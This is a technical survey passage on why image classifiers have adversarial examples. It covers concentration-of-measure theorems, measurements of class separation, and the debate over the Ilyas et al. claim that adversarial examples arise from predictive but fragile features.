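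A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, classified 20 million new points without an error. PGD still found misclassified points at an average distance of only 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. The projection step returned each point to its own sphere, so every misclassified point still belonged to its original class. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

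Their theorem explains how errors can be so rare and yet so near. If a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions. This holds whatever the shape of the error region.

On a sphere of radius 1, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.045 when $n = 500$. Nearly all the points therefore lie close to the equator, whichever point we choose as the pole. Theorists call this concentration of measure. Errors are kept furthest from the other points when they form a single round cap, which is the counterpart of the half-space for Gaussian noise. In three dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the sphere extends 11 degrees from its pole. In 500 dimensions, it extends 84 degrees, so its edge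 is within about 0.10 of the equator.

The limit rises slowly as the error rate falls. It is 0.10 at one error in a hundred, 0.21 at one in a million, and 0.23 at one in ten million, not far above the 0.18 that PGD found. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance was close to the limit, so the networks' boundaries were about as good as their error rates allowed.

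One of the designs, a quadratic network, also showed where such rare errors come from. It rotates the input, computes $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2$, and compares the result with 1. It classifies every point correctly exactly when all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 coefficients were outside that range, but the estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$. A random point's length is spread over all the axes, so the mistakes in the coefficients average out, but an attacker can cause an error by moving the length onto the axes with the worst coefficients.

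Under the theorem, a model can still avoid adversarial examples by making no errors at all. The quadratic network, when trained on 50 million points, got every coefficient right and had no adversarial examples on the spheres.

Gilmer and colleagues did not claim that images behave like the spheres. They found a half-space that contained 1% of MNIST digits and lay an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away. This kind of geometry would allow a network to make as many mistakes on clean digits with its errors about five times further away. Digits vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in most others, while a sphere extends equally in all of them.

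### Theorems for other kinds of data

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth generator produces the images. The generator turns $d$ independent normal random numbers, called latent variables, into an image, as many image-generating networks do. Smooth means here that moving the latent variables by a distance $t$ moves the image by at most $Lt$. If no class covers more than half of the images, then for every classifier,

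$$P(\text{some perturbation of length} \le \eta \text{ changes the answer}) \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

At $\eta = 2L$ the right-hand side is 83%. A vector of $d$ latent variables typically has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$. If the images are about that long and $L$ is 1, a perturbation of length 2 is a fifth of an image's length when $d$ is 100 and a fiftieth when $d$ is 10,000.

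The proof applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to the latent variables and assumes nothing about the classifier, so it would hold for people too. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if people resist small perturbations, real images cannot come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

They also compared the bound with real networks, using a generator with 100 latent variables fitted to CIFAR-10. The bound implies that perturbations no longer than 10% of a typical image's length can change the answer on at least a quarter of the images. For two ordinary networks, about 0.02% was enough, and for an adversarially trained one, 0.2%. The bound was therefore 50 times as large as the perturbations that fooled the most robust network in the comparison.

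The same assumption gives one of the few proofs about transfer. If two classifiers disagree on a share $\delta$ of the images, then at least the share of images given above, minus $2\delta$, each have a perturbation of length $\eta$ or less that changes both classifiers' answers. The theorem shows that this shared perturbation exists, but doesn't guarantee that an attack on one model will find it.

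Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, did without a generator and assumed that no small region holds too many of a class's images. With pixel values between 0 and 1, every image is a point in a cube. Let $U$ be the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube, on a scale where images of pure random noise, which fill the cube evenly, have a density of 1. If the classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the cube, then with probability at least

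$$1 - \frac{U\,e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon},$$

the classifier either misclassifies a random image of the class or does so after a perturbation with an L2 length of at most $\epsilon$.

For noise images, a perturbation length of 1 gives 99.97%, however many pixels the images have. Real classes are far denser. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 class ranged evenly over only half of the brightness scale, $U$ would be $2^{3072}$, and the formula would guarantee nothing for perturbations shorter than about 18, roughly ten times the L2 length that the usual budget of 8/255 allows. If a class lies on a thin sheet within the cube, its density is infinite and the formula gives no guarantee, although Shafahi and colleagues suggest first thickening the sheet with a little random noise.

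They also proved that adding pixels does not by itself make adversarial examples harder to avoid. Replacing each MNIST pixel with a block of $b \times b$ copies multiplies both the unavoidable perturbation and the length of the image by exactly $b$. Tanay and Griffin had found this for linear support vector machines by enlarging digits, and the new theorem covers every classifier. In the experiments, CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool than networks for digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, with or without adversarial training, even though the enlarged digits have 3,136 values, slightly more than a CIFAR-10 image. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 pictures, which lowers $U$. They call the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker.

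Dohmatob's *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) is closer to the result for spheres. He explains in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) that theorems of this type require the inputs of each class to be concentrated, meaning that any set with a noticeable share of them is a short distance from nearly all the rest. They also require the classifier to make some errors on clean inputs. Under these conditions, nearly every input has an error close by.

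### Measuring concentration in real images

All these theorems would matter much more if real images were strongly concentrated. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) set out to measure how concentrated they are in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. The concentration function, $h(\alpha, \epsilon)$, is the smallest share of images that a region can contain after being enlarged by the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, if it contained at least a share $\alpha$ before. A classifier with a clean error of $\alpha$ must have an error under attack of at least $h(\alpha, \epsilon)$, because an attack can move any image within $\epsilon$ of the classifier's error region into that region.

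Nobody can try every region, so they searched only simple ones. For L-infinity budgets, they enclosed the densest clusters of images in boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. If enlarging a region adds few images to it, that is evidence that the unavoidable error is small. A better search can lower the estimate further. The table compares the best regions they found with the networks of Mądry and colleagues.

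| Data set and budget | Clean error, region | Error under attack, region | Clean error, network | Error under attack, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.35% | 8.28% | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 14.22% | 29.21% | 12.70% | 52.96% |

On MNIST, the network seemed close to the limit. On CIFAR-10, concentration could account for little more than half of the error under attack, and even that was an overestimate. When Mahloujifar and colleagues set the clean error at about 5% instead, their best region for CIFAR-10 had an error under attack of 18.1%. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott and colleagues (2021) searched among half-spaces and found one whose error under attack was 6.3%, barely more than its clean error. Their estimates were close to the clean error in every setting they tried, and they concluded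 that concentration is not an important cause of adversarial examples on these benchmarks.

This removes an obstacle but doesn't show how to build the better classifier. An error region that exists mathematically may not be one that a network can learn. The search also ignores which class each image belongs to, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that the labels are essential for finding the real limits.

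### Networks with random weights

Other theorists made assumptions about the network instead of the data. The simplest case is a linear classifier with random weights $w$, whose flat boundary through the origin passes close to almost any input $x$. The score $w^\top x$ is typically about $\|w\|\,\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ in size, where $d$ is now the number of input values, so $x$ lies about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ from the boundary. For an ImageNet image of the usual size, that distance is about $\|x\|/388$.

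Between 2020 and 2023, a series of papers proved that deep, fully connected networks with random weights have adversarial examples at nearly the same distance, and the last of them removed every condition on the width of the layers. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extended the existence proof to convolutional networks, but with longer perturbations and no method for finding them. In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel's *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* reduced the distance to the order of $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, essentially the shortest possible, and proved that a single gradient step is enough to find such a perturbation.

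Their proof sketch rests on three facts about a random network with two classes, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The score of the input is at most some constant $a$ in size.
2. The gradient of the score has a length of at least some constant $C$.
3. Within a distance of $2a/C$ of the input, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$.

If an attacker follows the gradient for a distance of $2a/C$, the slope therefore stays at least $2C/3$ and the score changes by at least $4a/3$, which is more than enough to reverse its sign. Neither $a$ nor $C$ grows with the size of the image, but the length of the image does. The third fact is a proven form of the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014.

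The theorem assumes independent Gaussian weights, as in a network before training, and a fixed number of layers, each not much wider than the one before. It also assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar proof to work for ReLU networks.

The theorem does not cover trained networks, because training moves the weights away from independent random values. An untrained network also has no accuracy to lose, so the theorem concerns unstable answers rather than adversarial examples in the usual sense. It shows that this instability can exist before the network has seen any data, but not whether ordinary training removes it, preserves it or replaces it with another kind. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* credits Vardi, Melamed and their colleagues with proofs for trained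 networks, but only for networks two layers deep.

### The distance between classes

The best-known support for the second claim, that robustness must reduce accuracy, was the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where an attacker could make the weak features of one class look like those of the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues tested whether real images come close to that situation. For each image, they found the training image with a different label that was closest in the L-infinity norm. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and a version of ImageNet restricted to a subset of its classes.

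| Data set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Perturbation budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

They set aside a few duplicated or very noisy images in the last two collections. The distance must be more than twice the budget, since an attacker could otherwise move two images of different classes to the same point. Every distance meets this condition, and the MNIST distance would meet it even at the more usual budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, training images of different classes would stay apart at budgets up to 0.106, or 27 grey levels, more than three times the usual eight.

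If possible images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust to any perturbation shorter than $r$. It assigns each input to the nearest class. Such a perturbation leaves an image less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

Dohmatob asked how much error an attacker can force on any classifier. Suppose an attacker pairs images of one class with images of another, so that the two images in each pair are within $2\epsilon$ of each other. The attacker can move both images to the point halfway between them. A classifier can give that point only one label, so it gets one of the two wrong. If the pairs include 20% of all images, no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 90%. The training images in the four collections contain no such pairs. Yang and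 colleagues report that other researchers who computed this kind of bound on standard data sets also found an unavoidable error of zero at typical budgets.

The theorem covers all possible images of a class, but the measurements cover only those in the collections. The proof also assumes a classifier with access to every possible image of each class. With a finite training set, a new photograph of a cat may well be nearer to a training picture of a dog than to any training picture of a cat. Yang and colleagues accept this limit and argue that any close pairs must be rare, because none turned up in the test sets.

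The networks they trained were consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and about 93% of attacked ones, so its decision boundary was both accurate and robust for nearly all the training images. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. Dropout narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. With TRADES on SVHN, at one setting of its robustness weight, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%, measured against a fairly weak ten-step PGD attack. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy, so some of the loss in clean accuracy remained.

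### Robustness can need more examples

If a good classifier exists but training doesn't find it, the cause may be too little data. According to Yang and colleagues, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, gives a linear classification problem in which L-infinity robustness takes more examples than plain accuracy.

Two Gaussian classes are enough to show the effect. Suppose an input has 10,000 features. Each feature has a mean of +1 or −1 in the first class, the opposite mean in the second, and a standard deviation of 5 in both. The learner, which isn't given the signs of the means, flips the sign of every training example from the second class, averages all the examples, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier. An attacker may then change every feature by 0.5.

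| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | under 0.01% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 29% |
| 9 | over 99.99% | 99% |
| 25 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With $k$ examples, each weight is the true mean plus noise of size $5/\sqrt{k}$. On a clean input, the effects of this noise mostly cancel over 10,000 features, so one example is enough. An attacker chooses the sign of each change based on the noisy weight, so the effects of the noise add up. To keep their total below the true signal, the learner needs a number of examples proportional to the square of the feature noise. The largest feature noise that still allows learning from one clean example is about $d^{1/4}$ for $d$ features, and at that level the number of examples needed for robustness grows with $\sqrt{d}$. A learner who knew the signs of the true means would be right almost every time, attacked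 or not, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict in this problem.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that it is hard to train deep networks to be robust classifiers that generalize well, and it emphasizes the amount of training data. Later experiments tested how much additional images help in practice.

Too little data can make robustness hard to learn, and it can also explain why robust training lowers clean accuracy. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan and colleagues showed that adding training examples can raise clean error even when the model can represent the true relationship exactly and every added example has the right label.

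A regression with two features is the smallest example. The true output equals the second feature. Among test inputs, the first feature has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. Both are zero in all the clean training examples, so those examples don't determine the weights, and a learner that chooses the smallest weights that fit sets both to 0. Its mean squared error is 1. Now add one correct example, in which both features and the output equal 1. The smallest weights that fit it are ½ and ½, and the error becomes ¼ × 100 + ¼ × 1, or 25.25. The error rises because the fit now gives weight to the first feature, which varies most and has nothing to do with the output. One more correct example, with the two features in a different ratio, would determine both weights and remove the error. On this account, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows.

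### Simple models

In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran put the blame on models that are too simple. According to Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, he described a classification problem in which every linear classifier satisfies

$$(\text{error under attack}) + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

for some positive number $\gamma$. As the clean error of a linear classifier approaches zero, its error under attack must approach 100%. Nakkiran argued that a more complex classifier can escape the conflict.

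In a variation on the task of Tsipras and colleagues, each of 1,000 features equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.55, and its opposite otherwise. A linear classifier that adds up all the features is right 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who shifts every feature by 0.2 towards the wrong class reduces that to about 0.1%. A linear classifier that uses a single feature is right 55% of the time with or without the attack. A classifier that rounds every feature to +1 or −1 before adding them up undoes the attack and stays right 99.9% of the time. No linear classifier can do this, because rounding is nonlinear.

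Nakkiran's argument fits the collapse of Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks under adversarial training, but it explains the CIFAR-10 results less well. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network was flexible enough to fit its training images almost perfectly, including the attacked ones, and it still lost accuracy on new images.

### How far robust training moves the ideal boundary

Morris, Murray and Stinson removed any limit on the model, so a classifier's boundary could have any shape. For a problem with two classes, they asked how far apart the boundaries of two ideal classifiers can be. One is the Bayes classifier, which always picks the more likely class at each input and so has the lowest possible clean error. The other has the lowest possible error under attack at a budget of $\epsilon$.

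In one dimension the answer takes a few lines. Suppose that the two classes are equally likely at $x = 0$. Near there, class 0 has a density of $a - b_0 x$ and class 1 a density of $a + b_1 x$. A classifier answers "class 1" above some threshold $t$. Under attack it fails on members of class 0 above $t - \epsilon$ and on members of class 1 below $t + \epsilon$. The total is smallest when the two densities at those points are equal, which gives

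$$t = \epsilon\,\frac{b_0 - b_1}{b_0 + b_1}.$$

If the slopes are equal, the boundary doesn't move. With slopes of 3 and 1, it moves by half the budget, and it never moves by more than the budget. The clean error rises by $(b_0 + b_1)\,t^2/2$, so halving the budget cuts the loss of clean accuracy to a quarter.

Morris and colleagues proved a general version for any number of dimensions and any norm. Within a bounded region, the two classifiers are at most a constant times $\epsilon$ apart if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ apart if it has corners. Corners allow a larger difference because robust training favours shorter boundaries and so rounds corners off. Cutting a corner back by a length $s$ reduces error under attack by about $\epsilon s$ but increases clean error by about $s^3$, because the cut has an area of about $s^2$ and the densities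 there differ by about $s$. The two effects balance when $s$ is about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

The earlier bound was of order $\epsilon^{1/(d+2)}$ in $d$ dimensions. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 3,072 dimensions, it gives 0.998, which is uninformative, while the new rates give 0.1 and 0.01. These figures leave out the constants, and in the smooth case the constant grows in proportion to the dimension, so the guaranteed distance for CIFAR-10 images could still be too large to be useful.

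The version for finite training sets is further from practice, because it needs at least about $\epsilon^{-1.5d}$ examples. At a budget of 8/255 and 3,072 dimensions, that is more than $10^{6900}$ images. The theorem also concerns the best possible classifier, not necessarily one that gradient descent would find. It is therefore evidence that robustness need not reduce accuracy much when the budget is small and both model and data are unlimited, but it is not an estimate of how much accuracy CIFAR-10 networks lose.

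Its assumptions also conflict with those of Yang and colleagues. Morris and colleagues require a positive density of inputs everywhere, including along the boundary, and class densities that cross there at a definite slope. Yang and colleagues assume that the classes are separated, which leaves the space between them empty, so many different boundaries there have the same clean error. Both theorems conclude that robustness reduces accuracy little or not at all, but they can't both apply to the same images.

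### Which assumptions real images meet

Researchers have confirmed only one of these assumptions on real images. In MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the classes are further apart than twice the usual perturbation budget, except for a handful of duplicates and noisy images. Nobody has established this for all the images that these datasets sample from.

The benchmarks that researchers have tested seem to lack the strong concentration that the first claim needs. Smooth generators with Gaussian latent variables produce convincing pictures but only approximate the real distribution. Nobody knows the density of real images well enough to check whether it is bounded above, as Shafahi and colleagues require, or positive, as Morris and colleagues require. No proof so far shows that a classifier of ordinary photographs must have adversarial examples within the usual perturbation budgets,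 or that it must lose accuracy to avoid them.

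## 2019 to 2026: predictive but fragile features as a common cause

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that adversarial examples arise because networks learn real patterns in their training data that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Earlier accounts had mostly treated adversarial examples as faults, caused by high-dimensional geometry or overfitting, which better training might remove.

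### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Suppose there are two classes, with the label $y$ equal to +1 or −1. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the object is. They scale it to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that for some $\rho > 0$,

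$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho.$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the worst perturbation within the budget, so that for some $\gamma > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even with $\gamma = 0$, because the attacker can make it point to the wrong label on average. In the task constructed by Tsipras and colleagues, an attacker can lower the strong feature's usefulness only from 0.9 to 0.7, but can lower the usefulness of the averaged weak features from 0.95 to −0.95.

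These definitions don't show that photographs contain non-robust features, or that networks use them. Ilyas and colleagues ran two experiments to find out.

### Ordinary training on rebuilt images

If non-robust features make networks fragile, then removing them from the training images should produce a robust network without adversarial training. Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete some of them, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network as a filter:

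1. Adversarially train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image, record the activations of the network's last layer before the class scores. These are the features that the robust network uses.
3. Start from a different training image, chosen at random, and change its pixels by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same activations.
4. Give the rebuilt image the label of the image whose activations it copies.
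5. Train a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way, and test it on ordinary test images.

Any pattern the robust network ignores should stay roughly as it was in the random starting image, which is unrelated to the label. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with a normally trained network as the filter.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
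|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

A network trained in the ordinary way on images rebuilt from the robust network had a robust accuracy of 48.20% at a budget of 0.25, more than ten times that of a network trained on the original images. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps hardly lowered this accuracy, so hidden gradients are an unlikely explanation for it. The network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Part of this gap came from the difference between rebuilt and ordinary images, since one such network had a robust accuracy of 62.49% on rebuilt test images but only 48.27% on ordinary ones.

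The result counts against any claim that ordinary training produces fragile networks regardless of the data. It doesn't remove the need for adversarial training, because making the images required an adversarially trained network.

### Learning from wrong labels

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features alone are enough to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues built the training set as follows:

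1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50.
2. Choose a target class for each training image. In one version the target is random. In the other it is the next class in a fixed order, so every cat gets the target "deer" and every dog gets "frog".
3. Use PGD to perturb the image until the network classifies it as the target. The L2 budget is 0.5 on CIFAR-10, too small for people to notice much.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
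5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels, then test it on clean images with their correct labels.

They did this on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dogs and birds. The table shows accuracy on clean test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
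| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

To a person, every label in the next-class version is wrong. Someone who learned from these pictures would call cats "deer" and mislabel nearly every test image. The new network classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, even though it had never seen a correctly labelled cat. Its only information about real deer came from the perturbations that had made the first network classify images as deer.

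If those perturbations had only exploited a quirk of the first network, the new one would have learned a pattern that doesn't help classify clean photographs. The networks also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a newer, separately collected test set, with 55% accuracy for random labels and 44% for next-class labels. The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret than those for Restricted ImageNet, where dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes. If the test images follow those proportions, a classifier that always predicts "dog" would be right about 58% of the time.

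*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion, draws on this work to argue that the features behind adversarial examples are useful for classifying natural images and are not just noise or overfitting, although people for some reason cannot recognize them.

### Excluding leakage of robust features

There is a simpler explanation for the random-label result. An attack that pushes an image towards "cat" might add a trace of something people would recognize as a cat, and the new network might learn from that.

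Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) illustrate the problem in *Discussion and Author Responses* with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The feature is robust because an attack that can change it by at most 0.1 can't reverse its sign. When images are given random labels, the feature is at first unrelated to the label. The attack then moves it by 0.1 towards the assigned class, so its average becomes 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for images labelled "dog". A network could learn that faint correlation and then classify real cats and dogs perfectly.

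In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy obtained with random labels.

This explanation cannot apply when the labels follow a fixed rule. If every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the attack moves the robust feature only from 1 to 0.9 for cats and from −1 to −0.9 for dogs. The feature therefore still strongly predicts the wrong label, and a network that relied on it would fail on the clean test set.

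Ilyas and colleagues measured which kind of feature the CIFAR-10 network had learned. On clean test images, it chose the correct class 43.7% of the time. It chose the next class, as it would if it had learned from the visible content of its training images, only 16.2% of the time. When they made the perturbations with a robust network instead, the network trained on the resulting images chose the correct class 5.8% of the time and the next class 65.5% of the time. It had learned the visible pattern, presumably because perturbations made for a robust network carry few non-robust features. With random labels, training on perturbations from the robust network still gave a clean accuracy of 25.2%, well above guessing, as would be expected from leakage.

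### Closeness, accuracy and transfer from one cause

Ilyas and colleagues used two Gaussian classes to show how such features bring errors close to clean inputs. The classes have opposite means, $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies. The most accurate classifier has weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If the features vary independently, each weight is the feature's mean divided by its variance.

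For example, suppose one feature has a mean of ±3 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of ±0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. They predict the label equally well, because each mean is three standard deviations from zero. But the classifier's weights are 3 and 30, so it is ten times as sensitive to the second feature. The distance from the centre of each class to the boundary is 3 when the classifier uses only the first feature, and about 0.6 when it uses both.

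Adversarial training leaves the means unchanged but makes the classifier behave as if the features varied more than they do. For small budgets, and a slightly simplified attacker, Ilyas and colleagues proved that it replaces $\Sigma$ with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ falls as the budget grows. With $\lambda = 10$, for illustration, the variances of 1 and 0.01 become 1.19 and 0.137, and the weights become about 2.5 and 2.2. The table compares the resulting classifiers.

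| Weights on the two features | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 30 (most accurate) | over 99.99% | 0.2% |
| 2.5 and 2.2 (formula with $\lambda = 10$) | 99.94% | 97.3% |
| 3 and 0 (first feature only) | 99.87% | 97.7% |

Relying less on the fragile feature makes the classifier robust but lowers its clean accuracy, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. Tanay and Griffin described a similar tilt of the boundary towards a direction in which the data vary little, but they attributed it to overfitting. Here the tilted boundary is the most accurate one, and more training data would not remove the tilt.

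Ilyas and colleagues describe another problem in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training picks an accurate and fragile one because the fragile feature also lowers the training loss. They don't claim that a drop in clean accuracy is always unavoidable. They add that robust training discards some of the information in each image, which would explain why it needs more examples.

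The account explains transfer through the data. Two networks trained on the same kind of images tend to learn the same predictive patterns, including fragile ones, so a perturbation that reverses a pattern for one network should also reverse it for the other. The shared directions that Tramèr and colleagues found across models would then correspond to shared non-robust features. Their results on altered digits also fit this account, since the linear and quadratic classifiers learned different patterns from those digits and adversarial examples stopped transferring between them.

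To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the next-class CIFAR-10 images made with the ResNet-50. They also trained the same five designs on the original data and measured how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled them. The designs that learned more from the mislabelled images were easier to fool by transfer, including by targeted attacks. A correlation over five designs is modest evidence, because designs that resemble the ResNet-50 might score higher on both measures for some other reason.

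### Adversarial examples without useful features

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published six comments on these experiments. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces them. The comment that most directly limits the theory is *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, in which Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that seem to contain no useful features.

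His attack searches for an image that fools one network, $f$, while ten others, $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$, still classify it correctly. For an image of class $y$ and a target class $t$, it uses gradient steps to minimize

$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y).$$

If reversing a pattern that all the networks use fools $f$, it also fools the other ten and raises the second term. The attack therefore has to find a weakness that only $f$ has. Nakkiran ran the attack on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 and tested the resulting images on a newly trained network that the search had not used.

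| Attack | Fools the source network | Transfers to a new network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

These are all targeted rates. Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment with next-class labels.

| Perturbations in the training images | Correct class on clean test images | Next class on clean test images |
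|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L-infinity | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned to associate the visible content with the shifted labels and learned nothing useful about the correct ones. An adversarial example can therefore exploit a fault specific to one network, with the same limit on perturbation size and almost the same success rate.

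In the PGD rows, the new network followed the visible content more often than the non-robust features under the L-infinity attack, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues had found. Nakkiran used a smaller network and an L2 budget of 2.5 instead of 0.5. Which features a network relies on more seems to depend on details of the set-up, but even 23.7% is much more than a network relying only on visible content should achieve.

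Nakkiran also constructed a task where overfitting produces adversarial examples even though there is no fragile pattern to learn. Each image is all black or all white, with a little noise at each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier separates black from white even if an attacker can change each pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images was robust after one pass through the data. But when training continued until the network also fitted the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image.

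Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so correcting faults such as overfitting will not remove them all. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, because a new network learned nothing from the perturbations that didn't transfer. When they added his data set to their comparison of learning and transfer, it fell close to the existing trend.

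That reply is reasonable, but it leaves the theory narrower than its title suggests. The mislabelling experiments show that PGD finds useful features, even though nobody designed it to. They don't measure how much robustness a network would gain if it stopped using such features but kept the flaws specific to it.

### Disputes over what counts as a feature

Nakkiran also objected to the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. For any robust feature, one can write down another function that gives the same values on all real images but different values on inputs very close to them. That function meets the definition, so every data set has such features, and the definition can't be used to identify anything special about photographs.

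Goh (2019) raised a related problem in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. The sum of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can count as both useful and non-robust, even though only the robust part predicts anything.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted that the definition allows such cases, but argued that their experiment excludes them. An attack on Goh's combined feature would reverse only the useless part. The useful part would still match the visible content, so training on next-class labels would teach the new network the wrong answers. Since the network learned many right answers, some of the patterns that the attack reversed must themselves predict the label, which the definition alone does not guarantee.

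Eric Wallace suggested in another comment that the new network copies the old one. In his experiments, a network trained on another network's ordinary mistakes could learn to classify clean images. If a moderately accurate network calls a horse on grass a "frog" because frogs often appear against green, a network trained on that mistake learns to associate green with frogs, an association that is often correct. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis, since copying features helps on new images only if those features predict the label. The copying also worked between different architectures, so it could not be a transfer of parameters.

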